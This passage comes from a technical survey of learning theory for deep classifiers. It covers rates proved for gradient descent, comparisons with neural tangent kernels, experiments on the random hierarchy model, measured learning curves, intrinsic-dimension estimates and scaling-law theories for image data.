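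n^(−1/(2κ²+2) + ε)

for any ε > 0, whatever the size of the image.

With windows of two by two pixels, the exponent is just under 0.1. This is close to optimal for a function of four pixels with smoothness 1/2, but the theorem gives the same rate when the smoothness is 1, where the optimal exponent would be about 0.167. The exponent is much smaller for windows large enough to contain a recognisable object, falling to 0.005 at ten by ten pixels.

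The theorem also requires more than n^(2κ²+7) parallel networks. With κ = 2 and only 1,000 images, that is more than 10^45 networks, and the number of training steps grows like the 3/2 power of the number of networks. The proof uses so many randomly initialized networks so that some start out, by chance, close to what the task requires. Gradient descent then only has to give these the right outer weights.

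The hierarchical max-pooling model described earlier is more realistic. In *Learning of deep convolutional network image classifiers via stochastic gradient descent*, Kohler, Krzyżak and Sänger (2024) prove a rate for this model with the logistic loss and stochastic gradient descent, using one example at a time. For components with smoothness β of at least 1, they obtain the same exponent as for the exact minimiser, the smaller of β/(4β + 8) and 1/8, with a factor of (log n)² in the bound. If the label is nearly certain for most images, the exponent doubles, as expected when the square-root conversion is no longer needed. With a million examples, "nearly certain" means that η is above 0.97 or below 0.03 for all but about 3% of images.

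Even with the exponent at its maximum of 1/8 and a prefactor of 1, the first bound stays above 1 until n reaches about 10^29. The number of parallel networks must exceed e^(2n^1.5), which is about 10^868 for n = 100 images. During training, the inner weights of all the networks together may move at most a distance of 1 from their starting values, so this theorem also depends on good networks being present at the start.

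Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the inner weights is not important in this line of work. They relate this to random feature networks, whose inner weights stay fixed. Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved that such a network needs exponentially many units in d, or exponentially large coefficients, to learn even a single ReLU unit. Kohler and colleagues question the practical relevance of that result, because similar networks with one hidden layer reach a rate of about n^(−1/2) for regression functions whose Fourier transforms decay fast enough. Both results can be right because such Fourier conditions, like Barron's, become stricter as d grows.

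In both theorems for images, the low-dimensional structure is built into the architecture. The filters have the same window sizes as the model for η, so the network does not have to learn which pixels belong together. The rates are therefore not evidence that gradient descent discovers this structure.

### Optimal rates close to a kernel

Other work trains a single ordinary, fully connected network so wide that it closely follows regression with the neural tangent kernel. The network's output is then nearly linear in the small changes to its weights. Earlier guarantees of this type for deep classifiers assume that the classes are separated.

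Two papers from June 2026 prove optimal rates without separation, but for least-squares regression rather than classification. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, treat ReLU networks. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, treat smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid. Both cover ordinary and stochastic gradient descent, and in both the excess squared error is at most of order

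n^(−2s/(2s+ν)),

up to logarithms, provided 2s + ν exceeds 1. Here s measures how smooth the target is by the kernel's own standard. A larger s means that the target has less weight on the patterns the kernel learns slowly. The number ν, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the kernel's function space is.

The proofs bound the distance between the trained network and the kernel method, and then use the known optimal rate for the kernel. For smooth activations and full gradient descent, the squared distance after T steps of size h is at most of order

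C^L·d·(hT)⁴/m,

where L is the number of hidden layers, m is their width and C depends on the activation. Longer training therefore needs a wider network. In the case s = 1/2 and ν = 1, the error bound is n^(−1/2) and the width must be at least of order C^L·d·n^(5/2). For 10,000 examples, that is 10^10 units per layer before counting d and C^L. Stochastic gradient descent needs a width proportional to n³.

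These widths are polynomial in n, unlike the network sizes in the max-pooling theorem, but the constant grows exponentially with depth. It multiplies the error bound as well as the width, by C^L for stochastic gradient descent and by C^(L·max(s, 1)) for full gradient descent. If C were 2, the bound for a network with 20 hidden layers would be at least a million times larger than the rate alone. Zhou and colleagues list improving the dependence on depth as future work.

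For ReLU networks, the required width grows only polynomially with depth. But the proved bound on the gap between the finite-width and infinite-width kernels shrinks more slowly with the width m, like m^(−1/6) compared with m^(−1/2) for smooth activations. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes a million times the width for ReLU networks, but only a hundred times for networks with smooth activations.

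A result for classification follows, although neither paper states one. If the labels are −1 and 1, the regression target is 2η − 1, and the excess risk of the sign of the network's output is at most the root-mean-square error. The classification exponent is therefore at least s/(2s + ν).

The input dimension reappears when s and ν are expressed in terms of ordinary smoothness. If a ReLU network's inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere, as the theory allows, the kernel's eigenvalue for patterns of frequency k decays like k^(−d), and a function with β derivatives has s = β/d and ν = (d − 1)/d. The classification exponent is then β/(2β + d − 1), which is optimal for a sphere, whose dimension is d − 1, when no noise condition is assumed. For small colour photographs with β = 1, the exponent is about 0.0003. The kernel for tanh networks is so strongly biased towards smooth functions that,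 with evenly spread inputs, only infinitely differentiable targets satisfy the condition for any positive s.

### Why the kernel comparison limits depth

Alberto Bietti and Francis Bach showed in 2020 that the eigenvalues of these ReLU kernels decay at the same rate for deep networks as for shallow ones. Extra layers therefore don't change s, ν or the guaranteed rate. An optimal rate here means that the network matches a kernel method on targets suited to the kernel. On some compositional targets, as described earlier, the kernel method needs exponentially more examples than an ideal search over deep networks.

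In both papers' proofs, training starts from a symmetric arrangement in which the units of the last hidden layer come in pairs with the same incoming weights but opposite output weights. The network's initial output is therefore zero everywhere. A small change in an earlier layer affects both members of a pair equally, so their contributions to the output cancel. As Zhou and colleagues note, the earlier layers therefore contribute nothing to the kernel. To first order, training adjusts only the last hidden layer, and the earlier layers remain a random transformation of the input.

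A network can benefit from composition only if its early layers learn useful intermediate quantities, such as the edges and parts of an object. Learning these requires the weights to move so far that the linear approximation fails and the bounds no longer apply. Zhou and colleagues describe guarantees for networks with substantial feature learning as an important open problem.

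## Experiments on synthetic data

Nobody knows η for real photographs, so we can't tell how much of a classifier's error is excess risk. Experimenters who generate their own data choose η, so they can compute the Bayes classifier and measure excess risk directly. They can also change one feature of the problem, such as the number of input variables, and hold the rest fixed.

### A wavy boundary with uneven noise

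Hu and colleagues tested their divided classifier on points spread evenly over a unit square. The Bayes boundary is x_2 = cos(6πx_1)/4 + 1/2, a wave with three full periods. If δ is the vertical distance to this curve, rescaled so that it never exceeds 1, the labels follow

|2η(x) − 1| = δ^K.

K is 1/k for x_1 below 0.3, 1 in the middle and k for x_1 above 0.7, with short transitions in between. Hu and colleagues tried k = 1, 5, 10 and 100. At k = 1 the separation is the same along the whole boundary. At k = 100 the labels on one side of the square are nearly certain even close to the boundary, while those on the other side are almost all coin flips. (Their theory has 1/K where this formula has K, but the boundary is symmetric, so the slip does little more than swap left and right.)

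Hu and colleagues trained one three-layer network of width 250 and five local three-layer networks of width 100, which together have slightly fewer weights. They fitted both classifiers to 1,000 examples with cross-entropy and tested them on a million new points. The Bayes accuracy is 68.75% for k = 1 and about 72% for k = 100 by design. The networks' accuracies appear only as curves, on an axis from 65% to 73%. The two classifiers do about equally well at k = 1, and the local networks do increasingly better than the single network as k grows. A second plot, covering samples of 200 to 12,800 examples, shows the excess risk falling more steeply for the local networks. The paper gives no numerical slopes for this plot, and it reports k = 5 in the main text but k = 10 in the caption and appendix.

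Hu and colleagues expected the growing lead from their theory, but their theorem does not predict the steeper slope. The cosine has derivatives of every order, so β can be arbitrarily large and ρ = (d − 1)/β arbitrarily close to 0. A single network's penalty for uneven separation is proportional to ρ, so at k = 10 both classifiers should have a rate exponent of about 0.52. In the theory, the region with the weakest separation also sets the rate, but at k = 100 mislabelling all of it would add only about 0.03 percentage points to the error, so the measured gap must come from elsewhere. Fitting the coin-flip labels on one side may distort a single network's predictions on the other.

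Each trained classifier also had at least 50,000 weights, whereas the theory's best size for 1,000 examples, with β = 2 and k = 1 and ignoring constants, is about three. All ten runs used the same training set, so the spread between them reflects only the random starting weights and the order of the examples, while the theorems average over training sets.

The simulation has only two inputs, so it cannot show either problem that the divided classifier has in high dimensions: the number of columns is huge, and the stated rate fails when β is below d − 1. The simulation is better evidence that local networks can help when training uses cross-entropy instead of the error count, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

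### Hinge loss against cross-entropy

Kim and colleagues compared the two losses, as described earlier, on real images, where the Bayes error is unknown. But the Bayes error is the same for any two classifiers on the same problem, so a difference in accuracy is also a difference in excess risk. They took the two classes that are hardest to tell apart from each of three collections: handwritten 5s and 7s, house numbers 4 and 9, and cats and dogs. Each reported accuracy is an average over 100 randomly chosen training sets.

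The standard errors printed beside the accuracies cannot be standard errors of an average over 100 runs. For house numbers with 50 examples per class, one of them is 0.08, which would imply a standard deviation of 0.8 between runs. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.5. The printed figures are probably the standard deviations themselves, which would make the true standard errors ten times smaller. The differences in accuracy are all smaller than the printed figures, but with the corrected standard errors, the logistic loss is ahead by more than chance in six of the nine comparisons and the hinge loss in one. This overstates the certainty somewhat, because the runs share a test set and the larger training sets overlap heavily.

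The synthetic square has many ambiguous labels, so it would be a better test of whether the logistic loss is suboptimal when class probabilities are not extreme. However, Hu and colleagues trained on it only with cross-entropy.

### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of artificial tasks, called the random hierarchy model, to find out how the required sample size depends on dimension. The model generates each input from its label. A label can expand into any of m different groups of s high-level features, much as "cat" might expand into a face, a body and a background. Each of those features can expand into any of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels, which produces a string of d = s^L symbols. The experimenter draws the rules at random and hides them from the learner.

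Groups that stand for the same feature are called synonyms. No group stands for two features, so the string determines the label, the Bayes error is zero and the test error equals the excess risk. The label is a composition of L stages, as in the staged theorems, but it lacks the smoothness they assume, because changing one symbol can change the label. The strings need not lie near a low-dimensional surface, since for some settings every possible string occurs.

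Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers, whose filters matched the groups. As the sample grew, the test error stayed close to that of guessing and then dropped sharply. With n_c classes, it reached a tenth of the guessing error at a sample size of about

n_c·m^L = n_c·d^(log m/log s),

which is polynomial in d. Fully connected networks with more than L layers behaved similarly, so depth matters more here than matching filters. Two-layer networks needed a fixed share of all possible inputs, and the number of those, n_c·m^((d−1)/(s−1)), is exponential in d. The table evaluates both formulas for s = 2 and n_c = m = 8, with eight symbols at each level.

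| Levels L | Inputs d | Examples for a deep network | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 4 | 16 | 33,000 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8.6 billion | 10^925 |

The experiments on two-layer networks used only four inputs (L = s = 2) and varied the number v of symbols. The results distinguish growth like v⁴ from the v³ growth of deep networks, but exponential growth in d is an extrapolation, because the number of inputs was fixed.

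The number of examples the deep networks need is polynomial but can still be enormous, as the last row shows. In this example, each level divides 64 pairs of symbols evenly among eight features, so there are about 2^174 possible sets of rules per level. An ideal learner could search every combination of rules for ten levels and keep one that fits all the examples. By the usual counting argument, it would reach the same accuracy with about 14,000 examples. If the formula holds at that depth, trained networks need about 600,000 times as much data as this search.

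### How networks find the hierarchy

Synonyms are interchangeable, so they occur equally often with each label. A learner can therefore identify them by counting how often each group of symbols appears with each class. For a typical group, these class frequencies differ from an even split by a relative amount of about √(mv/m^L), where v is the number of symbols per level. This signal weakens with depth because more random choices separate the label from the symbols. Among P training examples, about P/(n_c·m·v) have a given label and a given group in a given place, so the relative sampling error is about √(n_c·m·v/P). The two are equal at

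P = n_c·m^L,

which is the sample size at which the deep networks' error dropped.

Cagnetta and colleagues showed that a single step of gradient descent can do this counting in a simplified two-layer network whose input is one group. For the trained deep networks, they replaced groups in the input with random synonyms and measured how much each layer's output changed. From the second layer on, the outputs stopped changing under these swaps at the same sample size where the test error fell. This is good evidence that the networks solve the task by finding synonyms.

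Another experiment used rules that make every group equally common in every class, at every level. The task is still compositional, but the frequency of a group no longer gives any information about the class. The simplest such task is the parity of all the inputs. The convolutional networks still performed close to chance after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, so compositional structure alone was not enough for them to learn the task.

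A suitable architecture is not enough to avoid the curse. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks in the "lazy" regime, which the neural tangent kernel describes, the networks also suffered from the curse, even though their filters matched the task. Learning this task efficiently depends on feature learning, which the kernel-based guarantees leave out.

Earlier teacher–student work on regression had found a milder contrast between networks and kernels. As Cagnetta and colleagues summarise this work, when the teacher is a sum of functions of small image patches, the patch size determines how large a sample convolutional students need, even in the lazy regime. When the teacher depends on a few weighted sums of the inputs, a network with one hidden layer can exploit this. Neither structure explains why depth helps. A deep convolutional teacher allows long-range interactions, but the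 required sample size is then exponential in d again.

### Proofs and power laws

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved the result for deep networks in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They train a convolutional network one layer at a time, starting nearest the input. Each layer learns to predict the label from the first group of symbols alone, by least squares with a penalty on the weights. Its output approximates the probability of each label given that group, and this probability is the same for all synonyms. The next layer takes these outputs as its symbols.

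At level l, counted from the label down, groups that are not synonyms have label probabilities that differ by at least about m^(−l/2). Telling them apart takes about m^l examples. The bottom level, L, needs the most examples, so the whole network needs about m^L examples, up to smaller factors. This would also explain why the networks in the 2023 experiments learned all levels at the same sample size, since a sample large enough for the bottom level is more than enough for the others.

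The proof covers a network that is given the group size s in advance and a training method that few practitioners use. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples, which is the other half of the comparison, remains a conjecture.

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related result for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Neither the architecture nor the training method has to be designed around the hierarchy. But Ren and colleagues point out that the learner receives the correct intermediate results. For a photograph of a car, these might be labels for its wheels and windows, which most image collections lack.

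In the original model all rules are equally common, but in real data some features are much rarer than others. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) let the rule frequencies follow a power law. For classification, the error then falls as a power of n instead of dropping suddenly. The exponent depends on the rule frequencies, while the hierarchy affects a large prefactor. Two tasks of very different depth could therefore have learning curves with the same slope, so the slope alone cannot show whether a data set is hierarchical. For predicting the next symbol in a string, the rule frequencies change only local details of the curve, not its large-scale exponent.

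### From planted structure to photographs

Cagnetta and colleagues used their formula to estimate how many examples CIFAR10 should require. For ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000, which they describe as comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose the numbers of levels and synonyms because the values seemed reasonable, without measuring either. Two levels would give 250 to 2,250 examples, and four would give about 6,000 to 500,000. Because the estimate varies so much with these choices, agreement on the order of magnitude is weak support for the model.

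*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, calls the synthetic data a "toy model" of real data. The experiments show that deep networks can learn a hierarchy built into the data, provided the low-level features correlate with the label, but they cannot show that photographs contain such a hierarchy. A more direct test would look for the same mechanism in networks trained on natural data. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest trying this with language, where a researcher can swap synonyms and check whether the activations of the inner layers change.

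## Learning curves and intrinsic dimension measured on real data

A 32-by-32 colour photograph has dimension d = 3,072. If η has smoothness β = 2, α is 1, and the input density may fall to zero, the minimax exponent is 4/3,078, or about 0.0013. Halving the excess risk then takes about 2^770 times as much data. Going from a single training image to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 would cut the guaranteed excess risk by only 1.4%. Networks trained on real photographs improve far faster than this.

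### Measured learning curves

Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported in 2017 that test error falls roughly as a power of the training-set size in image classification, speech recognition, language modelling and translation. In their experiments, a better network design lowered the error at every training-set size but barely changed the exponent.

D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, give more recent figures for images. They trained a simple convolutional network, a ResNet (a deeper network whose layers add corrections to their inputs) and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines information across them. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR100 (photographs of the same size in a hundred classes). For each training-set size, they drew random subsets,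 trained 5 to 30 times, recorded the lowest test error during training and fitted a power law.

| Data set | Training images | Convolutional | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89 to 48,000 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR10 | about 5,000 to 47,000 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR100 | about 5,000 to 47,000 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

The uncertainties are at most 0.09. On CIFAR10, halving the test error takes 3.4 times as much data with the ResNet, 16 times with the convolutional network and 27 times with the transformer. The transformer on CIFAR100 is the slowest case and needs about 320 times as much. Even its exponent of 0.12 is about 90 times the worst-case value.

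The exponent depends on the network here, contrary to what Hestness and colleagues found. The ResNet's exponent on CIFAR10 is more than twice the other two, so the images alone cannot determine it. Moderate weight decay made no clear difference to the exponents on CIFAR10, nor did changing the convolutional network's optimiser.

### Why the comparison is rough

The theorems concern excess risk, while these experiments measure total test error, which includes the unknown Bayes error. If the Bayes error is above zero, the excess risk falls faster than the total. At any point on the curve,

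exponent of the excess risk = exponent of the total error × (total error / excess risk).

If half of the remaining errors are unavoidable, a measured exponent of 0.25 means the excess risk is falling with an exponent of 0.5. Correcting for the Bayes error would therefore widen the gap between the worst-case rate and the measurements.

The experiments also differ in how they set network size. In the theorems the network grows with n, and Hestness and colleagues similarly looked for the best network size at each sample size. D'Amico and colleagues kept each architecture at a fixed size. As n grows, the error of a fixed-size network approaches the lowest error it can reach, which may be well above the Bayes error.

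Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) show in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* how misleading an exponent can be in that situation. They trained networks with only about 1,000 weights on much larger data sets, and the test loss approached its limit at a rate close to 1/n on every data set they tried. The exponent of 1 describes convergence to the limit of a tiny network, so it is less impressive than it looks.

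The sample size n does not count the data used in pretraining. One Google network reached 99.37% accuracy on CIFAR10 after first training on about 300 million other images. Plotting that result at n = 50,000 would make learning look much faster than it was. D'Amico and colleagues avoid this by training only on subsets of each data set.

The last difficulty is the narrow range of n. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 the largest training set is only 8 to 12 times the smallest. A power law that fits over this range need not hold beyond it, and a minimax rate describes what happens as n grows without limit. Suppose a small component of the excess risk, amounting to 0.5% of images, falls as n^(−0.0013), while the rest falls quickly. The slow component would be practically constant in any feasible experiment, so it would be included in the fitted estimate of Bayes error. The measurements show that most of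 the error on these images does not follow the worst-case rate, but they can't rule out a small remainder that does.

### From neighbour distances to a dimension

The most popular explanation is the manifold assumption described earlier, that photographs lie near a surface whose dimension m is far below 3,072. Several groups have tried to measure m.

The usual method starts from the distances between images. Suppose the data are evenly spread over an m-dimensional surface near some image x. A ball around x with half the radius then contains about 2^m times fewer neighbours. More generally, a neighbour inside a ball of radius T lies within a fraction u of that radius with probability u^m. The logarithm of T divided by the neighbour's distance therefore averages 1/m. If T_j is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

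m ≈ 1 / (average of log(T_k/T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1).

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel proposed this estimator in 2004. Pope, Zhu and colleagues applied it to standard image sets in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021). They averaged the logarithms over all images before taking the inverse.

In two dimensions the average logarithm is 0.5, so the nearer neighbours are typically about 40% closer than the k-th. In 26 dimensions it is 0.038, and they are only about 4% closer. A high estimate therefore depends on small relative differences between distances.

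The table gives their estimates with 3 and 20 neighbours, and those from three other methods they tried on some of the same data. The two-neighbour method uses only the ratio of the first two distances. GeoMLE is designed to correct for uneven density and curvature. The graph method measures distances along the surface by adding up short steps between neighbouring images.

| Data set | 3 neighbours | 20 neighbours | Two-neighbour method | GeoMLE | Graph method |
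|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 13 | 15 | 25 | 7 |
| SVHN | 9 | 19 | 7 | 21 | 6 |
| CIFAR100 | 11 | 23 | 9 | 93 | 8 |
| CIFAR10 | 13 | 26 | 11 | 96 | 7 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 43 | – | – | – |

All of these estimates are far smaller than the number of pixel values, which is 150,528 for the ImageNet photographs, but the methods disagree with one another. GeoMLE estimates a dimension of 96 for CIFAR10, while the graph method estimates 7. The two-neighbour method gives handwritten digits a higher dimension than photographs.

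### How far to trust the estimates

Pope and colleagues preferred the Levina–Bickel estimator because it did best on images whose dimension they could control. They made these images with a generative network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture, holding all but a few of the numbers at zero. With ten numbers left free, the dimension can be at most ten. The estimates settled near ten for pictures of basenji dogs but were too low for several other kinds of picture.

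In the same test at higher dimensions, the estimates fell well below the number of free inputs to the generator. With 10,000 generated pictures and k between 3 and 25, they were between 20 and 32 for 64 inputs and almost the same for 128. The generator may not make full use of its inputs, so this alone does not prove an underestimate. Another experiment gave clearer evidence. It added noise to CIFAR10 that varied in 256 independent directions, so the true dimension was at least 256, but the estimates were only 20 to 28. An estimate of 26 for the original photographs is therefore compatible with a much higher true value.

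*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight methods. On 698 pictures of one sculpted face, which differ only in two camera angles and the lighting, the intrinsic dimension should be 3, but the methods returned estimates from 3.5 to 25.7. For the digit 1 in MNIST, seven methods returned estimates from 8 to 15, and the eighth returned 85.

Another approach, introduced in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022), uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Such a model moves a slightly noisy image back towards the data surface, so the directions of many such moves show which dimensions lie off the surface. According to *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025), this approach estimates 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the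 digit 9, and later work found that the estimates of Pope and colleagues were severely low.

A proof that an estimator of intrinsic dimension converges does not show that it is accurate on a finite sample. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) prove that their estimator approaches the true dimension as n goes to infinity, for any smooth surface on which the density is bounded above and below. They note that convergence slows as the dimension rises. To correct for finite samples, they calibrate the estimator on Gaussian data of known dimension. For most real data sets they use dimensions from 10 to 40, which builds a rough guess at the answer into the estimate.

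Estimates of intrinsic dimension that are too low may also rank data incorrectly. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove that the layers of an ordinary network cannot raise the dimension of the data, because each layer can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Yet published estimates almost always rise through the early layers before they fall again, so they must be wrong about the order of the layers as well as the size of the dimension. This does not show that the estimates rank data sets incorrectly, but it means we cannot simply assume that their bias is consistent and cancels out when data sets are compared.

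### Whether learning gets harder

Pope and colleagues also tested whether a higher intrinsic dimension makes learning harder. In their cleanest experiment, they generated images of basenjis and beagles by varying 16, 32, 64 or 128 numbers, then trained a ResNet to tell the breeds apart. The network needed more images to reach a given test error when more numbers varied. This result doesn't depend on any estimator of intrinsic dimension.

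They then kept all 128 numbers free and resized the pictures to between 16 and 256 pixels a side, which had little effect on the number of pictures needed. Enlarging a picture this way only copies pixels, so it adds coordinates but no new variation. A bound that depends on the number of coordinates gets steadily worse as the pictures grow, although the problem has not changed.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Pope and colleagues took five random pairs of classes from each of MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR10 and ImageNet and reduced the images to the same size. Data sets with higher estimated dimension were mostly harder to learn, but some learning curves crossed at small sample sizes, and SVHN and CIFAR10 were closer in difficulty than their estimated dimensions suggested. The data sets also differ in many other ways, such as how similar the two classes in a pair look. Adding noise to CIFAR10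 raised both its estimated dimension and the number of examples needed, but noise also hides the object, which may raise the Bayes error.

CIFAR100 does not fit the prediction that data of lower intrinsic dimension is learned faster. Pope and colleagues estimate a lower dimension for it than for CIFAR10 at every k they tried, yet all three networks of D'Amico and colleagues learned it more slowly. CIFAR100 has ten times as many classes, but this may not be the reason, since the exponent did not visibly change when Bahri and colleagues merged its classes into broader categories. If that result carries over to the networks of D'Amico and colleagues, the difference must come from the images, even though their estimated dimension is lower.

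### Predicting the exponent from the dimension

The simplest test is to put an estimated dimension into the formula for smooth η. The next table varies only d, with β = 2 and α = 1.

| Value used for d | Source | Exponent | Data factor for halving the excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | colour values in a small photograph | 0.0013 | 2^770 |
| 152 | diffusion estimate for the digit 9 | 0.025 | 780 billion |
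| 43 | ImageNet, 20 neighbours | 0.082 | 4,900 |
| 21 | CIFAR10, 5 neighbours | 0.148 | 110 |

With d = 21, the predicted factor of 110 is about four times the top of the measured range for CIFAR10, 3.4 to 27, so a low dimension could account for nearly all of the mismatch. With d = 152 it could not, so the explanation depends on which estimator of d is used. Halving the error on MNIST, whose digits are easier to classify than CIFAR10's photographs, took only about three to four times as much data.

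The smoothness of η is also unknown, so it can be adjusted to match the measured exponents. With d = 21 and α = 1, a smoothness of about 4 gives the convolutional network's exponent of 0.25 on CIFAR10, and a smoothness of about 37 gives the ResNet's 0.56. With d = 152 instead, matching the ResNet's exponent would require a smoothness of about 270.

Two physics-inspired theories remove this freedom by predicting the exponent from the dimension alone. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, consider a network with N weights and unlimited data. They suppose that it divides a surface of dimension d into about N cells and fits a linear function in each. The cells have side s = N^(−1/d). A linear fit to a smooth function leaves an error of order s², and both squared error and cross-entropy grow with the square of that error. The excess loss is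 then of order s⁴, or

N^(−4/d).

Bahri and colleagues extend the argument to n training examples and a very large network. A new input is about n^(−1/d) away from its nearest training example. They prove that the loss is at most of order n^(−1/d) if the network fits every example and neither it nor the target changes too quickly. They then argue less formally that a smooth target and a locally linear network should give n^(−4/d). This matches the known rate for a function with β = 2 and noise-free values. With noisy values, the exponent for squared error would be 4/(4 + d). *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) derives an exponent of this second form, 2/(2 + d), for β = 1 and tests it on language models.

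Both theories fit artificial data well. Bahri and colleagues trained students on the outputs of random teacher networks with two to nine inputs and found exponents close to 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan used up to 19 inputs and varied the size of the student. They also tested targets that were the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six others. A network can learn the two functions separately, so the six-input function alone should set the exponent. The measured exponent did correspond to a dimension of about six, although the full input had nine dimensions.

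In the teacher experiments, the exponent matched 4/d when Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from the activations of the student's last hidden layer. The match was worse when they used the actual number of inputs as d, with a best-fitting multiplier of about 5.5 instead of 4. They attribute part of the difference to random teachers that don't use their inputs fully, and more complicated teachers brought the multiplier down to 4.6. The estimator's downward bias may explain some of the rest.

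For real images, the calculation is short. The table uses the five-neighbour estimates of Pope and colleagues and the exponents of D'Amico and colleagues.

| Data set | Estimated d | Predicted 4/d | Measured exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 | 0.36 | 0.54 to 0.69 |
| CIFAR10 | 21 | 0.19 | 0.21 to 0.56 |
| CIFAR100 | 18 | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.37 |

The predictions have the right order of magnitude and are much closer than 0.0013. But the theory predicts a larger exponent for CIFAR100 than for CIFAR10, and it gives a single exponent for each dataset, while the measured exponents differ between networks by up to a factor of three. The theory also concerns the loss, whereas the measurements concern the error rate, although both Bahri and colleagues and Sharma and Kaplan found that the two fall at similar rates in their own experiments on images.

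Their own results on real data are also mixed. Sharma and Kaplan report a good match for CIFAR10, using convolutional networks with about 5,000 to 70,000 weights, but less clear power laws for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. For a GPT-type language model, the measured exponent implied a dimension of 53, but estimates from its activations were at least 90. Bahri and colleagues describe the relationship on standard image sets as "less clear" than for teachers and students.

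Sharma and Kaplan regard 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, since a target with simple structure may be easier to learn than its dimension suggests. The language model satisfies that limit, but almost any result would, given how strongly the estimators understate high dimensions. For example, the transformer's exponent of 0.12 on CIFAR100 is below 4/18, but it would satisfy the limit if the true dimension were 33 or more. The theory is therefore hard to refute with present methods, because it allows exponents above 4/d, and those below can be attributed to estimator error.

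### Missing assumptions or the wrong tool

Statisticians usually conclude from the mismatch that the assumptions leave something out. Tepakbong and colleagues write that suitable regularity assumptions can often close the gap between theory and practice, and they propose one about the margin between classes. Other candidates are low dimension and compositional structure. Hu and colleagues argue that bounds that depend on the size of the network class but not on the data distribution offer little guidance unless someone also works out the best rate for the task.

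Most bounds are proved by uniform convergence, which limits the largest gap between training error and true error over a whole class of classifiers. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in 2019 that such bounds may be unable to explain deep learning, even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces.

The main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a weak signal that reveals the label, followed by a long list of random noise values. Training multiplies each input by its label of 1 or −1 and uses the sum as the weights. On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the score for the correct label, and the noise adds almost nothing if the list is long enough, so the classifier is nearly always right. On a training input, that input's own noise adds another 32, because the weights contain a copy of it.

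Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input gives a data set exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. But the classifier's score on each altered input is 4 − 32 = −28, so it gets all of them wrong. It has almost no true error, yet its error on this typical data set is 100%. A uniform bound on the gap between the two errors has to cover this case, so it can't be much below 1. Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in a trained ReLU network that separated two spheres, one inside the other.

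They also observed that bounds based on the size of the weights can grow with n, because the weights grow during training. D'Amico and colleagues found similar growth in the spectral complexity, a measure of how strongly a network can amplify its inputs. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky had used this measure in a 2017 bound, which is proportional to the spectral complexity divided by √n and by the margin of the network's predictions. For the ResNet on CIFAR10, the complexity at the point of lowest test error grew roughly in proportion to n, apart from a constant offset. Unless the margins grow faster than √n, the bound gets worse with more data while the test error falls.

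Defenders of uniform convergence replied that a small change to the argument makes it work. In 2020, Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proposed bounding the error of a simpler stand-in for the trained classifier. In the linear example, deleting the noise part of the weights gives a stand-in that classifies both the original and the altered data correctly. An ordinary uniform bound covers this stand-in, and its true error is close to that of the trained classifier. Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro suggested, also in 2020, considering only predictors that fit their training data perfectly. This excludes the troublesome pairing of the trained classifier with the altered data, which it does not fit. They showed that this version can explain learning in a linear regression problem where the usual two-sided version fails.

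This dispute matters for the gap between network bounds and the minimax rate, but it has little bearing on the gap between the minimax rate and practice. The exponent of 4/3,078 comes from a lower bound that applies to every learning method, not from uniform convergence, so a better proof technique can't improve it. Such a technique could help show that a network's error falls quickly on a narrower class of problems, but researchers would still have to identify which class contains photographs.

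### Bounds computed for one trained network

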